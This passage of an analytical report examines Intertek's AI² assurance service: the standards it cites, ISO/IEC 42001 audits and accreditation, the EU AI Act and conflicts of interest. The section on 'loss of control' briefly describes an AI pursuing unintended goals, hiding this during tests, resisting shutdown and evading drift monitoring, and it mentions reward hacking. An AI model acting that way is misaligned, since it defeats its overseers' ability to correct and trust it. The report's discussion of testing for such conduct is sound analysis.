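Two newer documents on Intertek's list need some caution. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, ISO/IEC TS 22440 is due to set requirements for the subject covered by TR 5469, but ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* shows that its third part was still a committee draft in April 2026. UL 3115 contains certification requirements for AI-based products and comes from UL Solutions, an American testing company that competes with Intertek. In UL Solutions' *Building Trust in AI* (2026),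 the company's chief scientist, Robert Slone, said that its service for such products then consisted entirely of document review, so a reference to UL 3115 does not prove that anyone has run the product.

| Document | Pass mark or guidance | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP lists | Ranked risks, no pass mark | Language models 2025, agents 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | Background on methods | Published 2021, still listed by ISO |
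| ISO/IEC 5259 series | Measures and management requirements, no universal score | First parts published 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TR 24027 | Guidance | Published 2021 |
| ISO/IEC TS 12791 | Methods for reducing bias, no universal limit | Published 2024 |
| IEC 61508 | Requirements with failure-rate targets | Second edition 2010 |
| ISO 13849 | Requirements with failure-rate targets | Part 1 revised 2023 |
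| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Guidance | Published 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Requirements planned | Part 3 in draft, April 2026 |
| UL 3115 | Certification requirements | Published October 2025, not yet a UL Standard in May 2026 |

Only the two established functional-safety standards contain numerical targets, and these targets apply to the safety controls rather than to a model's accuracy. For most of the other tests, Intertek and the client have to agree on a threshold.

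### What Intertek publishes about its methods

Intertek's service pages and case studies name the standards but do not give thresholds, sample sizes, sample reports or the names of AI² testing clients. Of the three case studies, only the insurer's specifies how much access the testers had. Access matters because a tester who can inspect the training data or the model's internals can look for faults that an anonymous visitor might never trigger.

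Competitors disclose more on some of these points. UL Solutions (2026) named Qcells and Omniconn as the first companies with UL 3115 certifications, and BSI names iVolution as a client of its AI performance check. The Swiss testing company SGS has published an open paper, *Robustness and performance of AI applications*, on how to measure both. Outsiders therefore have more to examine, although this does not prove that the competitors test better.

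A sample report with invented data would let buyers see whether Intertek reports margins of error, without exposing security clients, who have good reasons to stay anonymous. Until Intertek publishes one, a buyer should ask for an example along with the proposed threshold and level of access. Intertek's downloadable white paper, *A Comprehensive Guide To AI Quality Assurance*, may also have more detail.

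### Two meanings of "loss of control"

Intertek lists "loss of control" among the risks that AI² helps to manage and defines it as "models adapting in ways teams can't predict", which is close to drift. For example, a stock-forecasting model that keeps learning from new sales might start to over-order, and its owner could then monitor it, retrain it or go back to an earlier version. Stewart's article lists the broader "loss of human oversight" as a separate risk but does not define it.

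AI safety researchers usually use "loss of control" to describe a more serious problem, in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. Such a system might pursue a goal its developers did not intend, conceal this during tests or resist being switched off. Monitoring for drift could miss the problem because a deceptive system might score well on every routine measurement.

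Intertek tests agents for unsafe behaviour and adherence to boundaries. In the government case, the testers also looked for "excessive agency", or actions beyond the system's intended role. The British government's testing framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, goes further and recommends testing whether agents exploit loopholes in their goals (reward hacking) and whether people can still override them.

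Intertek's list includes no test explicitly for deception, such as comparing how a model behaves when it appears to be under observation and when it does not. The list also includes no test for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Intertek's assessment against the EU code might include a review of a developer's own work on such risks.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, evaluates the most advanced models before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities but note that it depends on developers' goodwill because it cannot compel them to share their models. Intertek's narrower tests are probably more useful to a retailer that rents the model behind its chatbot, but those tests provide no evidence that the model is free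 of deception or dangerous capabilities.

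## Certification, accreditation and independence

Most AI² work ends in a report or an action plan, and only the ISO/IEC 42001 audit can end in a certificate.

### How the audit works

To meet ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation needs an AI policy, clear responsibilities, an assessment of its AI's risks and effects, and controls to deal with them. It lists the controls it has chosen in a statement of applicability. According to NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist in which India's accreditation board reproduces the rules for certification bodies, this statement defines the scope of the certificate. Anyone reading a certificate has reason to check its scope closely, because a bank, for example, might seek certification for the department that runs its fraud detection and leave out the one that scores loan applicants.

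The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditor reads the organisation's policy, risk assessment and statement of applicability, and judges whether the organisation is ready for the full audit. In stage 2, the auditor interviews staff, watches them work and looks at records to see whether they do what the documents require. For example, if the invented Irish retailer's customer-service manager had to approve every change to the refund chatbot's instructions, the auditor would ask for the approvals of some of last year's changes.

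An auditor sees only a sample, and the audit report must include a disclaimer saying so. If staff made 200 changes and 40 of them had no approval, an auditor who picked five at random would have a 32% chance of missing the problem. If the auditor picked 20, the chance would fall to about 1%. The rules call for "appropriate sampling" but do not set a sample size.

The auditor records each breach as a nonconformity but must not suggest its cause or a remedy, which the retailer has to work out itself. The certification body must verify that a major breach has been corrected before it grants a certificate, but for a minor breach it can accept a plan for correcting it. Someone who did not carry out the audit then decides whether to grant the certificate.

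An ISO 42001 certificate is valid for three years, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. The certification body carries out a surveillance audit within twelve months of the certification decision and at least once in each later calendar year, except when recertification is due. Surveillance audits cover complaints, changes and earlier nonconformities, among other things, but unlike the recertification audit, they do not necessarily cover the whole system.

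Between visits, the retailer must report major changes to its management system without delay. A new version of the model behind the chatbot might not count as a major change, even if the chatbot then behaves quite differently.

### What the certificate attests

The certificate means that the auditor found, from the evidence they saw, that the management system met ISO/IEC 42001 within the stated scope. It does not show that any AI model is safe, so the certificate that Schellman gave Anthropic in 2025, for example, does not establish the safety of a particular Claude model. An auditor may check that the retailer tested its chatbot and acted on the results, but does not have to repeat the tests.

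Certification rules require an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services, and the holder may not put the certification mark on a product or its packaging. The rules also specify that a management-system audit "is not a legal compliance audit".

Intertek's claims about certification vary in strength. In the company's accreditation announcement, Sofia Liebon, who manages its global programme for these audits, promises clients assurance that their AI systems "are being managed with responsibility and care", which is about what a certificate can support. Intertek SAI Global, the group's Australian assurance business, tells organisations that certification lets them reduce the operational and reputational risks of AI. That is plausible, since a company with a named owner for each system should notice faults sooner, but the audit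 does not measure whether those risks fall.

### Who checks the certification body

A customer who sees the retailer's certificate has to trust the certification body, which the retailer chose. Accreditation is meant to justify that trust. An accreditation body assesses whether the certification body is competent and impartial. Examples include UKAS in Britain, JAS-ANZ in Australia and New Zealand, and ANAB in the United States. A firm can sell audits without accreditation, but its customers then have little evidence of its competence and impartiality beyond its own claims.

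Accreditation bodies work from two standards. ISO/IEC 17021-1 contains the general rules for certifying management systems of any kind. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for those who audit AI management systems, according to UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*. ISO and IEC released ISO/IEC 42006 on 7 July 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025).

Under ISO/IEC 42006, an auditor needs at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, at least one year's experience related to AI systems, 24 hours of audit training and some supervised audits. For up to two years after the year of publication, team leaders can count information-security audits in place of AI ones, presumably because few people had led an AI audit when the standard appeared. A year's experience is probably enough to follow how a client approves its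 models, but may not be enough to judge whether the client's tests were any good. The team as a whole, however, must have the skills the audit's scope requires.

### Intertek's accreditation record

Intertek (2025) announced its accreditation by JAS-ANZ on 30 July 2025, about 15 months after it first offered the audits. The delay does not in itself reflect badly on the company. Accreditation programmes for the new standard were only starting; ANAB, for example, opened its own in January 2024, according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 42001 AI Management Systems*. Accreditation bodies also watch auditors at work as part of their assessment, so a certification body needs some clients before it can qualify. But anyone who relies on an Intertek certificate from those 15 months has reason to ask whether accreditation covers it.

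The announcement refers only to "Intertek" and to certification around the world. *Celebrating out first AI Management System Accreditation*, published by the accreditation body JASANZ (also written JAS-ANZ), names Intertek SAI Global as the accredited organisation and confirms that it was the first under the scheme. It was not the first in the world, because SGS (2025) had announced accreditation by ANAB in April. By September 2026, four certification bodies held the JAS-ANZ accreditation, according to techpartner.news' *A Good Certification Group becomes accredited body for AI management standard* (2026).

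Intertek does not appear to have completed UKAS accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in Britain. In September 2025, UKAS named seven certification bodies as "nearing completion", including Intertek Certification Ltd. UKAS gave the first accreditation to BSI, which announced it on 17 November 2025. At least three more of the seven have followed. Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026) reported ISOQAR's accreditation in March, and LRQA has announced its own. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026), which lists what TUV UK may certify, included ISO/IEC 42001 by 8 June.

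UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026) for Intertek Certification Ltd, dated 30 October 2026, covers eleven types of management system, from food safety to private security, but not AI. On that date, a British buyer therefore could not get UKAS-accredited certification to ISO/IEC 42001 from Intertek Certification Ltd. UKAS gives no reason for the omission, which does not show that Intertek failed an assessment.

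No Intertek company appears among the applicants that ANAB listed in September 2026, but ANAB may already have accredited one, since the list covers only applicants. A buyer in the United States can check ANAB's register to see whether an Intertek company's accreditation includes ISO/IEC 42001.

Named holders of Intertek certificates are hard to find. Nexon Asia Pacific, a technology company, appears to be one, because a press release on Medianet (2026) profiles both Nexon and Intertek SAI Global and mentions the latter's ISO/IEC 42001 accreditation. BSI, by comparison, names the software company Miro as a holder and says more than 100 organisations are working with it towards certification. Intertek may well have other clients who prefer not to advertise. A certification body must normally confirm to anyone who asks whether a particular client holds a valid certificate and what it covers.

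### The certificate and the EU AI Act

Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act is separate from ISO/IEC 42001 certification. The provider of a high-risk AI system has to show that the system itself meets the Act's requirements, for example on accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity. A company that sells recruitment software could hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and still have to complete this assessment before selling the software in the EU. The certificate does not give the presumption of conformity that EN 18286 now gives for quality management.

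The EU AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start of most duties for high-risk systems, and 2 August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. A company should check the amended text before planning around either set of dates.

Accreditation by JAS-ANZ does not make Intertek a notified body, the outside assessor that some high-risk systems need under the AI Act. Intertek did not claim that status in the accreditation announcement. BSI (2025) said in November 2025 that it was under evaluation for designation as a notified body. Clients can check any Intertek company in the Commission's public database of notified bodies by searching for the exact legal entity. They would also need to check that the designation covers the AI Act, because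 designation under another law, such as the one on medical devices, does not automatically extend to AI.

### Advice and certification under one name

Intertek calls AI² independent, which is true in the sense that Intertek assesses other companies' AI systems and has no product of its own to defend. But it also sells advice, training and certification under the AI² name. If Intertek's advisers designed a client's risk procedure, its auditors have a reason to find that procedure sound.

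ISO/IEC 17021-1 bars a certification body from management-system consultancy. The ban also covers the rest of its legal entity and any company it controls, but not every company in a larger group. Accredia (2020), the Italian accreditation body, accepts a group that contains both a consultancy and a certification body, provided the certification body manages the risk. If both serve the same client, two years should normally pass between the advice and the certificate.

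ISO/IEC 42006 contains more detailed limits for AI:

| What the certification body does for an ISO/IEC 42001 client | Position under ISO/IEC 42006 |
|---|---|
| Teaches a public course with generic content | Allowed |
| Teaches an in-house or client-specific course | Outside the exemption for training |
| Checks the audit's scope and the client's readiness | Allowed if that is the only purpose |
| Points out opportunities for improvement during an audit | Allowed without specific solutions |
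| Recommends solutions for the client's AI systems or processes | Barred |
| Carries out the client's internal audit under another name | Barred |

Intertek's public courses on the standard should raise no independence concerns. The gap analysis, with its promised action plan, is harder to classify. Accredia allows gap analyses that propose no specific solutions, so a plan that only lists what is missing may be acceptable, but one that explains how to fill the gaps looks much more like consultancy.

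The two-year gap also limits how much of AI² one client can use, making it hard for the programme to be both "end-to-end" and "independent" for a client that takes management-system advice from an Intertek business. If that advice ended in March 2026, the client would normally have to wait until March 2028 for an Intertek certificate or go to another certification body.

### Intertek's reply and what it leaves open

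Intertek addresses the conflict in a footnote on both the accreditation announcement and its *ISO 42001* service page. The company states that Intertek Assurance does not provide consulting for management-system certification, and that any consulting elsewhere in Intertek is "separated and independent from testing and certification activities".

The footnote makes Intertek's policy clear, and the policy agrees with ISO/IEC 17021-1. The JAS-ANZ accreditation makes it somewhat more credible, at least for Intertek SAI Global, because an accreditation body has to examine impartiality. But Intertek does not identify the companies that give AI² advice, explain whether staff move between advising and auditing, or mention the two-year gap. The footnote also leaves some of the testing work unclear. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies only to management-system certification, so it would not stop Intertek from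 helping a client write a technical file and then assessing it.

Marketing is another weak point. A certification body must not present its work as linked with that of a management-system consultancy. In its accreditation announcement, Intertek recommends combining ISO/IEC 42001 certification with AI² services that include "readiness assessments and governance frameworks". This wording is at least awkward beside the footnote, but whether it breaks the rule depends on whether those services amount to management-system consultancy, which is for an accreditation body to decide.

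The client pays for the audit regardless of any internal separation at Intertek. ISO/IEC 17021-1 recognises this as a potential threat to impartiality, as Accredia notes, and Intertek's competitors are also paid by the clients they audit. Intertek is large enough to lose any one AI audit client without much harm. But the group also wants its clients to buy several services, so refusing a certificate could put revenue from those services at risk as well as the audit fee. The main protections are the separate decision-maker and the accreditation body's checks.

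A certification body must track conflicts of interest that arise from ownership. The sale to EQT will give Intertek another relationship to monitor, because private equity groups own many companies. If Intertek audited another business owned by EQT, it would have to treat the shared ownership as a risk and possibly decline the work.

### How others in the market draw the line

The accounting firm PwC launched a similar set of services a month after AI². PwC UK (2025) describes its formal assurance over AI controls as "distinct from" its advisory services, and counts testing and validation as advisory. This makes it easier for a buyer to see which PwC services lead to a formal assurance opinion. PwC still sells both under one heading, "Assurance for AI", and a clear description doesn't prove that the separation works better in practice.

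BSI warned in November 2025 that firms were racing to advertise AI audits, raising the question of a "wild west" of unchecked or unaccredited providers. The concern is reasonable, but BSI competes with Intertek and issued the warning while announcing its own accreditation. BSI also offers training, pre-certification assessment and certification under one name, much as Intertek does.

The British government has less of a stake in AI assurance, although it wants the industry to grow. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reports that the UK's AI assurance market has more than 524 companies and contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. Third-party assurance firms made up a relatively small part of the market and faced "numerous barriers". According to UKAS's summary of the roadmap, the government promised to professionalise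 the field, strengthen skills frameworks, improve information sharing and set up an innovation fund. These measures suggest it was worried about uneven quality, a shortage of skills and assessors' access to information.

Access is also a practical problem in ISO/IEC 42001 audits, because a client can tell the certification body that its source code or raw data is too sensitive to show. The certification body must then decide whether it can audit the management system properly without them. If it cannot, the audit must wait until the client agrees to suitable access.
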